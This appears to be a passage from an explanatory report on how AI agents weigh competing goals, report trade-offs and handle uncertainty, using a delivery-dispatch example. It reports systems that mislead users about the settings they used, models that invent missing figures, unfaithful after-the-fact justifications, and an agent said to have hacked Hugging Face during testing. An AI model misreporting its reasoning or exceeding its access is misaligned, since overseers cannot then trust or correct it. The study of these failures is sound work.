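| Road | Time (minutes) | Cost (euros) | Value of the average trip (euros) | Average value of the trips (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 58 every time | 40 | 10 | 10 |
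| Ring | 40 or 70, equally often | 38 | 12 | −13 |

The ring road takes 55 minutes on average, but half of the deliveries that use it are late. The bonus therefore averages 25 euros, and the firm loses 13 euros a trip. An agent that applies the utility function to the averages still chooses the ring road, because it assumes that the ring road always earns the bonus.

Researchers call the two calculations the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR). With **R** for the list of results from one run and u for the utility function, they are:

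$$\text{SER} = u\left(E[\mathbf{R}]\right) \qquad \text{ESR} = E\left[u(\mathbf{R})\right]$$

For a weighted sum, the utility of the average outcome always equals the average utility, so the dispatch agent gets 76 euros for route C either way. The two can differ when the utility function has a threshold or is curved. Roijers and colleagues describe a policy that has higher averages than its rival on both objectives but zero utility in every run. This can happen if utility is the product of the two objectives and each run earns 3 on one and 0 on the other, with each objective earning the 3 half the time. Both averages are then 1.5, which gives a utility of 2.25, although the utility of every run is zero.

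Whether ESR or SER is correct depends on what people value. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average patient's, so ESR is correct. Mannion and colleagues suggest SER for a government that funds different sectors over a series of decisions, where fairness depends on the overall pattern. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats a common rule of thumb that SER suits a policy used many times while its returns accumulate. The accumulation matters more than the repetition. The van may visit the hospital a thousand times, but ESR is still correct if the hospital decides on the bonus separately for each delivery. If the hospital based the bonus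 on the average time over a month, SER would be correct and the ring road would be the better choice.

The ring road is also faster on average and cheaper, so by the usual test it dominates the town road, and an agent that discards dominated options would discard the road it should use. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, therefore extend stochastic dominance to several objectives. In the hospital example, a trip on the town road always takes at most 58 minutes and costs at most 40 euros, while a trip on the ring road meets both limits only half the time. But only the ring road ever gets there within 40 minutes, so the agent keeps both options. To make this comparison, the agent must maintain a distribution over the returns, as *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) notes,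 which takes more data and memory than an average.

### Safety limits under doubt

Some goals work better as limits than as quantities to trade off against other goals. Mannion and colleagues suggest that an agent first keep only the options where the probability of a harmful event is below an acceptable threshold, then compare those options on other goals.

When a figure is in doubt, the limit has to state how sure the agent must be that a route meets it. Suppose the firm wants average emissions of no more than 8 kg. If the agent uses its best estimates, only C passes, at 6 kg. If the firm wants to be at least 80% sure, C fails, because it has a one-third chance of emitting 10 kg. No route then qualifies, so the agent needs a further instruction. It could use the route most likely to meet the limit, which is C, or refuse to send the van. These options have very different consequences, so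 the firm should choose between them in advance.

### Testing a choice against many scenarios

People often can't agree on probabilities or prices, and robust decision making is a way to choose without them. An analyst calculates how each option performs under many combinations of assumptions, then looks for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. The analyst also looks for the conditions in which that option fails.

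For the van, there are eight scenarios if C emits 4 or 10 kg of CO2, each kilogram costs 50 cents or 2 euros, and a unit of the incident rate costs 5 or 10 euros.

| Route | Scenarios where it's cheapest | Scenarios where it's within 5 euros of the cheapest | Largest regret (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 12.00 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6.00 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 8.50 |

Route B is the most robust choice. It misses the 5-euro margin only if C emits 4 kg and both prices are high, and the agent can report that condition to the manager. In real studies, analysts may use thousands of scenarios and search them by computer for such conditions.

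The counts depend on which scenarios the analyst includes, so they are not probabilities. If the analyst added ten more scenarios in which CO2 is expensive and route C is clean, C would look much more robust, even without any new information about the road. A firm that knows CO2 will cost 2 euros should leave out the 50-cent scenarios.

### What is it worth to find out?

The agent may be able to check C's emissions before it chooses. If it knew the true figure, it would take C for 72 euros in the 4 kg case and B for 78 euros in the 10 kg case. The expected cost would be 2/3 × 72 + 1/3 × 78 = 74 euros. Without the information, the best expected cost is 76 euros, so the information is worth 2 euros a trip. With CO2 at 50 cents, the information is worth nothing because the agent would take B either way.

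The doubt is about C's average, so one good measurement would apply to every later trip. If the firm makes 1,000 trips a year, the information is worth 2,000 euros.

A real test can be wrong. Suppose a few trips with a fuel meter identify the true case 90% of the time. The agent would then follow the test, and its expected cost would be 74.60 euros, so the test is worth 1.40 euros a trip. A test that is right only two times in three is worth nothing, because even after a reading that favours B, C would be no more expensive than B on average and the agent would have no reason to switch.

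*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and lists several recent systems that use it to decide when a language-model agent should ask a person a question. One of them appears in Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*. The agent holds a set of beliefs b about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. For each possible question q, the agent imagines the answers y, works out its new beliefs after each one, and subtracts the cost c of bothering the user:

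$$\text{NetVoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. The threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake. The dispatch agent is only 67% sure of C's emissions at either CO2 price, so it would ask even when the answer couldn't change its choice. Dong and colleagues compared the methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, it scored 14.14 when the penalty for each question was small, against 11.49 for the best threshold.

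Someone still has to decide how much the user's time is worth. The probabilities come from the language model, and an overconfident model will undervalue questions. The method also considers only one question at a time, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found such combinations in planning tasks where a human operator knows things that the agent doesn't. They measure the cost of not knowing a fact by its regret. A plan's loss ℓ is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. The regret of a fact is the loss of the safest plan, judged both with and without the fact:

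$$\Delta = \min_x \max\left\{\ell(x;\text{without the fact}),\ \ell(x;\text{with the fact})\right\}$$

If Δ is zero, some plan is best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask. In one task, where two vehicles collect passengers, a 25-minute limit on each ride had a regret of zero for an agent that knew only the written records, but 0.141 for one that had learned all the other hidden facts.

A fact can also change the result without changing the choice. In a sweet factory, the true price of glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stayed the same, so the regret from keeping that recipe was zero. The price of maltose did change the best recipe. An agent that looked for the facts with the largest effect on profit could therefore ask about facts that don't affect its choice.

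Tang and colleagues tested whether four language models could tell which missing facts mattered to a plan. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. For example, an early return time might matter for one vehicle but not for another. Three of the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the others, while the fourth hardly asked anything. On the largest tasks, the gap disappeared. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, 58 to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28% when they received every fact at the start. A language-model agent probably needs a separate solver to work out which doubts matter.

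### Whose attitude to risk should the agent follow?

If nobody can check C's emissions, the firm must choose between paying 78 euros for certain and taking a gamble that costs 76 on average. Some managers would pay the extra 2 euros to avoid the gamble. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should respect that preference.

Most people are cautious in this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56 to 81% of participants avoided risk, 13 to 29% were neutral, meaning they cared only about the average outcome, and 6 to 15% sought risk. Sometimes people are cautious because a second million euros would improve their lives less than the first, and a utility function can include that. The dispute is about caution that remains after everything is included in the utility function.

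In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) describes a rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. If every life counts equally, an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved must choose the second accident, where the team would save 1.5 people on average. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

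Suppose a designer sets the rule for 100 such decisions. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. At this scale, the cautious rule of always choosing the first looks hard to defend. Thoma gives a similar example with self-driving cars, where a cautious rule would cause about 300 deaths over 100,000 dangerous moments and a neutral rule about 200.

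The right attitude therefore depends on whom the agent stands in for. An agent that represents the individual who would otherwise have decided should be able to share that person's caution, while one that represents the designers or regulators who control many agents at once should be neutral. Thoma thinks both answers have drawbacks. Neutral agents will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone, and their users will have to accept a decision they would never have made. Designers of cautious agents will know that the agents will almost certainly produce worse results overall.

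Thoma's calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that good and bad luck cancel out. But if the emissions formula behind the doubt about route C is wrong, it is wrong for every van. Over 1,000 trips, C would total either 72,000 or 84,000 euros, against 78,000 for B, so repeating the trip makes the gamble larger but no safer. A manager who dislikes the gamble on one trip has at least as much reason to dislike it as a policy. The case for neutrality is stronger for a company whose agents serve hundreds of firms with doubts unrelated to one another.

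Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about an agent. As a proxy, it acts in the user's name and should copy the user's attitude to risk. As an off-the-shelf tool, it exists to get good results, and its developers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within limits. They use retirement savings to show how the two can conflict. Someone who picks the safest option for every investment will very probably retire with less money, so a good adviser may need to take risks that the client would have refused. But a client who learns that an adviser took those risks may feel wronged even if the investments did well. Copying the user also has limits, since no developer should build a self-driving car that imitates a driver who goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

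Copying the user's attitude also requires knowing it, and measurements of it vary with the method and the situation. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when a user's attitude is unknown, the agent should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Under that rule, the dispatch agent would probably choose B.

Language models already have their own attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and recorded the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the offers rose one token at a time.

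| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Newer models were mostly close to neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund for teachers and chose a guaranteed 6% return over an even chance of 12% or 2%. It acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average, but argued that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. The same reasoning applied in the hospital example, where the average result did not show the harm of a late delivery.

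Four of the six models tested at different stakes became more cautious as the sums grew. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. A firm that tests an agent only on small decisions could therefore misjudge how it will handle large ones. Presentation also affected the results. When the researchers showed the offers separately instead of together, Claude Opus 5's score moved by about 1.5 tokens, more than the gap between its choices for itself and for a person. These were mostly hypothetical bets with even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that they may not predict what the models do as working agents. A firm that cares about risk should state its attitude to risk in the agent's instructions, then test whether the agent follows it.

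### Acting, gathering data or handing the choice back

The agent should act at once if no credible figure would change its choice, as with CO2 at 50 cents. It should also act if finding the true figure would cost more than it would save, as with a 300-euro fuel-meter test that would save 1.40 euros on a single trip. In this second case, the agent follows the firm's rule for risk and reports the 7 kg break-even value.

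For a route that the firm will use 1,000 times a year, the same test is worth 1,400 euros, and the agent should arrange it. Deliveries can continue during the test. Twenty metered trips along C would cost at most 120 euros more than sending those vans along B, and would save 120 euros if C is clean. A reading can only help with trips that start after it arrives.

More data can't settle every choice. The agent should hand the decision back to a manager if it depends on a price nobody has set, if no option meets a safety limit, or if the expected-cost and worst-case rules lead to different choices and the firm hasn't said which rule to use. The manager's time costs more than the few euros at stake on one trip, so the agent should ask for a rule that also covers future trips.

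The agent also needs to ask precise questions. In Tang and colleagues' study, 43% of replies from people who received a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A user asked "Is route B acceptable?" may answer only yes or no. A more useful question would be: "C costs 6 euros less than B if it emits 4 kg and 6 euros more if it emits 10 kg. I estimate a two-thirds chance of 4 kg. Do you know of any fuel records for that road? If not, should I choose C for its lower average cost or B for its certain cost?"

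## What do language-model agents report when goals compete, and what are they asked to report?

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its dispatch agent with a language model that can search the web, read the firm's files and book vans. If the manager asks why it chose route B, the model can write a table of four routes and three objectives within seconds. A planning agent with separate objectives would have a value vector for each route before it chose one, but a language-model agent usually has no such vectors, so the figures may first appear in the table.

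Some of those figures may come from documents, such as the cost from an invoice and the emissions from the toll company's website. If the model found no incident rate for route C, it may write "1.1" anyway, because a number of about that size fits the column. The manager can't tell which figures came from a document, which the model calculated and which it made up. The firm can require the model to give a source for every figure or write "no data" where there isn't one. But this wouldn't show whether the figures determined the choice, which the model may have made before producing any of them.

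### Leaving the calculations to a solver

A more thorough remedy is to let the language model handle the conversation while a solver, a program that searches for the best option under a stated rule, computes the results. Fouilhé and colleagues divided the work this way for goals that a plan either meets or misses. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) does the same for objectives measured in numbers. Ceyhan works for the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway and tried the system on its data.

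A session with ParetoChat runs in a loop:

1. The user types a request, such as "find a solution that balances both objectives".
2. The language model decides whether the message asks for a new solution, comments on an old one or asks for a summary.
3. If the user wants a new solution, the model turns the request into settings for the solver.
4. The solver finds the best solution it can under those settings and returns its result on each objective.
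5. The model reports the results and explains how it translated the request.
6. The user saves the solution, rejects it or asks for something different, and the system keeps the reaction for the next round.

In symbols, round t has two parts:

$$f_t = L(u_t \mid I, H_{t-1}, S_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = \arg\max_{x \in X} f_t(z(x))$$

Here u is the user's request, I is a description of the problem, H is the history of the session and S is the set of solutions found so far. The language model L produces f, a rule for ranking value vectors. The solver then searches the feasible options X for the one whose value vector z(x) ranks highest. The rule can be a weighted sum, a strict order of priorities, a target for each objective, or a limit on some objectives while the solver optimises another. The model can't add constraints to the problem or change how the solver works, so a misunderstanding can lead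 to an unsuitable solution but not an infeasible one.

Step 5 matters most for a trade-off report. A user who asks for "balance" leaves the model to choose the weights, and the user can correct them only if the model discloses them.

Ceyhan's example session shows that this explanation can mislead. The user was choosing among 14 delivery plans that differed in total cost and average delivery time. The user asked for balance and received a plan costing 9,000 euros with an average time of 36 minutes, along with an explanation that both objectives had a weight of 50%. The solver had rescaled each objective from its lowest to its highest value, a range of 96,000 euros for cost and 20 minutes for time. With equal weights, one minute was therefore worth 4,800 euros, and a plan that was one minute faster but cost 5,000 euros more narrowly lost. Stating the value of 4,800 euros per minute would have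 given the user something to disagree with, whereas a 50% weight sounds fair to almost anyone.

The user then asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. The system returned a plan that took 34 minutes and cost 25,000 euros, and explained that it had looked for a time as close as possible to 30. But the list included a plan that took exactly 30 minutes and cost 100,000 euros. According to Ceyhan, the system avoided this extreme because the user had earlier asked for balance. That may have been sensible, but a user who believed the system's explanation would conclude that nothing faster than 34 minutes existed. An accurate explanation would be "I weighed your 30-minute target against cost, so faster plans may exist."

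### A simulated user with hidden preferences

To test whether the conversations lead to good solutions, Ceyhan had another language model play the user. A hidden formula, the value function, scored each solution. The simulated user could look up the score of any solution it received, but neither it nor ParetoChat knew the formula. The simulated user had to work out its preferences by trying different solutions, as a person might.

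Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods. In the reference-point method, the user sets a target for each objective. In NIMBUS, the user looks at a solution and states which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. The tests used knapsack problems, where the solver chooses items that fit within a weight limit, and set-partitioning problems, where it divides up a group of elements. Ceyhan ran each method 30 times on each type of problem, with up to 15 rounds per run.

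The main measure is the relative value gap:

$$g = \frac{V^* - V(\hat{z})}{V^* - V_{\min}}$$

V(ẑ) is the score of the solution that the simulated user finally chose, and the other two terms are the best and worst scores on the Pareto front. A gap of 0% means the user found the best solution. These are the averages when the hidden formula was a weighted sum:

| Problem | ParetoChat | Reference point | NIMBUS |
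|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 5.3 solutions seen, gap 0.84% | 13.3 seen, gap 2.82% | 14.0 seen, gap 0.96% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 6.1 seen, gap 4.15% | 18.1 seen, gap 1.60% | 17.8 seen, gap 6.36% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 5.6 seen, gap 6.46% | 19.5 seen, gap 1.58% | 14.8 seen, gap 6.18% |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 5.6 seen, gap 0.43% | 9.5 seen, gap 0.35% | 10.5 seen, gap 0.25% |

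ParetoChat's users looked at far fewer solutions than users of the other two methods, mainly because ParetoChat returns one solution per round and the others can return several. All three methods took about six to eight rounds. ParetoChat did about as well as the others with two objectives, but the reference-point method was clearly better with three or four.

ParetoChat did worse when the formula penalised large shortfalls on an objective more heavily than small ones. Its average gap was then the largest of the three methods on every type of problem, ranging from 0.7% to 3.4%, compared with 1.2% or less for the reference-point method. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to make at least 15 attempts with the weighted-sum formula, the gap on problems with three objectives fell to 1.7%, and the user found the best solution in nine of 30 runs instead of one. Those sessions took ParetoChat about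 11 minutes to run, while the older methods took about half a minute in their ordinary sessions.

The simulated user and ParetoChat both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have led to fewer misunderstandings than there would be with a dispatcher in a hurry. The experiment scored only the solutions and didn't check whether ParetoChat explained its settings accurately. The example session suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

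### Assigning couriers

Just Eat Takeaway's live system assigns orders to couriers using weights or priorities that the company sets in advance. Ceyhan ran ParetoChat on past data to explore what other settings would have done. One case had 449 orders and 284 couriers. The three objectives, all in total minutes, were delay at pickup, delay at delivery and couriers' travel time to the pickup point. This is part of the session:

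| Request | Setting the model chose | Pickup delay | Delivery delay | Travel to pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | 80% weight on delivery delay | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| Minimise it further; what is the minimum? | 80% weight again | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| The same request again | 90% weight | 4 | 285 | 668 |
| Minimise it with the lexicographic method | Strict priority for delivery delay | 10 | 285 | 668 |
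| Minimise pickup delay | Strict priority for pickup delay | 0 | 2,034 | 853 |
| Find a balance | Equal weights | 4 | 368 | 476 |

The user asked three times for the lowest delivery delay, and each time the model gave the solver a weighted sum, which can stop short of the minimum if reducing the delay further would worsen the other objectives too much. The model switched to a strict priority only when the user named that method. The new solution had the same delivery delay and travel as the previous one but 6 more minutes of pickup delay, so the previous one dominated it. The company's solver doesn't guarantee the best solution, and ParetoChat doesn't check whether an earlier solution dominates a new one before presenting it.

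In another case, with 349 orders, the model translated "now minimize delivery delay" into a strict priority but translated a similar request, "now minimize pickup duration", into a weight ten times as large as the others. A user who assumed that each result was the best achievable on its objective could be wrong about pickup duration.

Ceyhan concludes that the system has to show users its settings and let them correct them. Doing so helped here because the user knew what "lexicographic" meant. An operations manager might find a sentence about the consequences more useful, such as "I gave delivery delay most of the weight, but I did not look for the lowest possible figure."

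A user may need a warning even when the model translates the request correctly. When the user asked for the lowest pickup delay, the model gave it strict priority, as requested. Compared with the balanced solution, this cut pickup delay by 4 minutes but added 1,666 minutes of delivery delay. A poor search by the solver may explain some of that increase, but the user should still see the comparison before accepting the result.

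### Learning priorities through conversation

A user often can't state all their priorities at the start. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied this using a simplified version of a real problem: the San Francisco school district wanted to change its schools' start times. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 59,049 schedules. Staggering the start times makes busing cheaper, while keeping them close to the current ones disrupts fewer families. People care about other things as well. For example, a principal may know only that families at the school dread an earlier start.

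Drossman and colleagues gave each simulated principal, parent and official a utility function, had them talk to an optimisation agent as real people would, and scored the resulting schedule. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the agent reached the user's highest-utility schedule 65% of the time with a full conversation and 17% of the time when it had to answer after a single exchange. The single exchange did badly even when the simulated user tried to give all the relevant information at once.

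Seeing a concrete proposal seems to help, since people discover some of their requirements only when a schedule violates them. This is a reason to give users a draft trade-off report early and revise it after they respond. The final weights may differ a lot from those in the user's first request, so the final report should include the current ones.

The study also compared four agent designs, from a general-purpose chatbot to an agent with instructions and tools made for school scheduling. The tailored agents found better schedules in fewer exchanges. The general-purpose chatbots sometimes tried to list schedules without using a solver, and sometimes wrote code that misrepresented the problem but showed no sign of an error. Such a mistake is especially bad for a trade-off report because every figure is then calculated correctly from a wrong description of the problem. The tailored agents'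 advantage shrank with newer language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which is no longer the latest generation.

### Can language models supply the weights?

In ParetoChat, a user supplies the priorities. Some researchers have instead asked language models to play the people affected by a decision and supply weights on their behalf. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable such weights are in two healthcare problems, using Qwen3.5 models.

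The first problem was an outpatient clinic's appointment schedule, which trades patients' waiting time against doctors' idle time and overtime. Three agents, acting as intake staff, doctor and scheduler, rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. They then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging only scores in some runs and both scores and arguments in others. The initial ratings differed between roles and changed sensibly with conditions at the clinic. Discussion could make the ratings less responsive to those conditions and could erase or even reverse the differences between roles. Averaging the scores without discussion preserved those differences.

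Agreement among agents is weak evidence that the weights are right. Boresta and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of language models converged more strongly in debate than groups of people did. A report that gives "the weights agreed by the patient, doctor and scheduler agents" should also give each agent's scores from before the discussion.

In the second problem, the agents never stated any weights. They chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, which differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Boresta and colleagues inferred the weights from these choices with a statistical model that allows for the order of presentation. Such a model can be written as

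$$P(\text{chooses the first plan}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_W \Delta W + \beta_H \Delta H)}}$$

ΔW and ΔH are the first plan's advantages in waiting time and opening hours. The ratio of the two β terms gives the rate at which the agent trades one for the other. α measures how strongly the agent favors a plan for coming first. If α were 2, the agent would choose the first of two identical plans 88% of the time.

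The agents' choices depended largely on which plan came first. Boresta and colleagues tested six combinations of model and role, and found evidence in only two that waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of new choices over order alone. An analyst could still calculate a weight for the other four, but it would have little to do with waiting times or costs. Anyone who uses a language model to compare options can check for this by asking again with the options swapped.

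To allow for doubt about the weights, Boresta and colleagues replace each single weight with a range and apply the worst-case rule to the weights:

$$\min_{x} \max_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

f is an option's result on each objective, with less being better, and W is the set of plausible weights. For the clinic, the set covers the spread of the agents' scores. For the emergency department, it comes from repeatedly resampling the agents' choices and estimating the weights again.

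Suppose the dispatch agent has a price of 10 euros per incident but only a range for CO2, from 0.50 to 2 euros a kilogram. At the middle price of 1.25 euros, route B has the lower total, 70.50 euros against 71.50 for route C. At the least favourable price of 2 euros, B totals 78 euros and C totals 76, so the agent would choose C under the worst-case rule.

In the healthcare problems, the worst-case rule also often led to a different decision from average weights, in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and five of six for the emergency department. Uncertainty about the weights was therefore large enough to change the decision, although this doesn't show that the cautious decisions were better. The study measured how consistent the agents were and didn't compare their weights with those of real patients or staff.

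### What developers ask their models to report

Most people who use a language-model agent don't connect it to a solver. What it reports depends heavily on its training, and the largest developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI announced a reorganisation of the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

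Several of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec are relevant to trade-offs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. Human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals.

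The Spec also gives more specific examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. It must then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user wants the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. A model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 should still stop if the supplier's bank details change.

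In one example that comes close to a trade-off report, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must show those assumptions and let the person correct them. ParetoChat similarly requires the agent to explain how it interpreted the request.

Much of this continues earlier policy. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already wanted models to control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the two versions by the blogger thezvi, finds them similar overall, with some changes that matter here.

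The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects used to have root authority, the highest level, which users and developers can't override. It now has user-level authority, so a user can explicitly set it aside. For example, the firm's manager could tell the dispatch agent not to report minor side effects. thezvi regrets the change but relays another AI model's view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already permit.

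A rule in the new version does have root authority. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that decided its side effects weren't real could leave them out of its comparison. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) links the update to the scrutiny that followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

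OpenAI also changed its list of ways models can cause harm. The old list separated misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, while the new one puts both under failures that originate with the model. thezvi would have kept them separate. Trade-off reports similarly need to distinguish wrong priorities from wrong estimates, as in the robot and vase example.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a comparable document called a constitution. thezvi contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. It also asks Claude to avoid needless waiting during long tasks, for instance by asking someone a question while it continues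 other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something.

A model could follow all of these rules without reporting how each option would affect each objective. In the London example, the agent has to propose a budget and keep to it, but it doesn't have to report that a flight costing 600 dollars more would have arrived the evening before the meeting. The rules mostly prevent unauthorised or hidden costs, so a user who wants a comparison by objective should ask for one and name the objectives.

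Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. It used language models as judges, and the models it tested are now at least a year old.

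### When is a report worth reading?

If a manager earns 30 euros an hour and takes two minutes to read a report, each report costs 1 euro of the manager's time. For 200 deliveries a day, that comes to 200 euros and nearly seven hours. With CO2 at 50 cents, route B is only 3 euros better than route A. If a typical mistake therefore costs about 3 euros, the manager would have to catch a mistake in one of every three reports to break even. People who approve 200 reports a day are also unlikely to read the last hundred carefully.

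A report before the action is worth the delay if the action is expensive or hard to undo, such as signing a year's contract for the toll road or buying a non-refundable ticket. The London example suggests a way to keep such interruptions rare. The agent can present the main options once, get a budget and a deadline, and then work without asking until it would have to exceed one of them. As the invoice example shows, the agent also has reason to stop when the facts have changed in a way that whoever gave the original permission didn't foresee.

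A log is better for low-stakes, repeated decisions. The manager can read a few entries a day, chosen because the margin was small, a figure was unreliable or the result differed from the forecast. The agent has to write each entry when it makes the decision, recording the figures, prices and rejected options at that time. Suppose the price of CO2 rises from 50 cents to 2 euros after a trip in October, and the manager asks about the trip in December. Without a record, a language model would have to come up with its reasons again. Using the new price, it might apologise for a choice that was right at the time, or give some other reason for choosing route B.

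ParetoChat's history is a good model for such a log because it stores each request with the resulting settings and solution. Ceyhan plans to infer users' preferences from these records and supply them to the live system. Users would then not have to restate their priorities, but any request the model mistranslated would also affect later decisions, so someone should check the translations first.

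Reports on request use the fewest resources and suit a reader with a specific doubt. The agent should answer from the stored log entry, and run the solver again if the question is about an alternative it never considered. But a manager has to suspect a problem before asking, so these reports can't replace regular checks of the log. Even when the log is accurate, it takes separate tests to establish whether the listed reasons drove the choice.

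### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

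Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions weights or rejected options. A trade-off report would be one way to satisfy both, though something much shorter might also be enough.

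The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm therefore has to check which date now applies to its kind of system.

Choosing a road for a van is probably not a high-risk use, but the list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that assigns orders to couriers based on how fast each has worked in the past would probably be on that list, and a courier who lost much of their income as a result could ask the company to explain why.

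## Does the report describe what actually decided the action?

Suppose the dispatch agent sends a van along route B and reports that it priced a unit of the incident rate at 10 euros and a kilogram of CO2 at 50 cents. Those prices favour B, and every figure in the report may be correct, but the agent could still have picked B because it came first in a list and justified the choice afterwards.

A report is faithful if its stated reasons and weights match those that drove the choice, even if the choice was bad. If an agent ignores emissions and says so, its report is faithful, and a manager who reads it can give the agent a CO2 price. If the report is unfaithful, the manager may waste time debating an incident price that had no influence on the route.

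Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separate two properties of a trustworthy report. It is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it comes from the process that produced the behaviour. A report can be faithful without being grounded. For example, a language model might base its report that it avoids accidents on what most people do, and happen to be right. If someone retrained it to ignore accidents, it might still report that it avoids them.

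### Agents that choose by a formula

If an agent always picks the route with the lowest total, anyone can check its report by calculating the totals. At the reported prices, B has the lowest total, so an agent that follows its formula must choose B.

Such a report can still be unfaithful if one program chooses the route and another writes the report. If the CO2 price has changed since the trip, the second program may report a price that the first never used. This is another reason to store the prices with each decision.

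A faithful report can also contain bad estimates. The separate values that kept the Cliffworld agent stuck against a wall were far from the truth, but a report of them would have been faithful.

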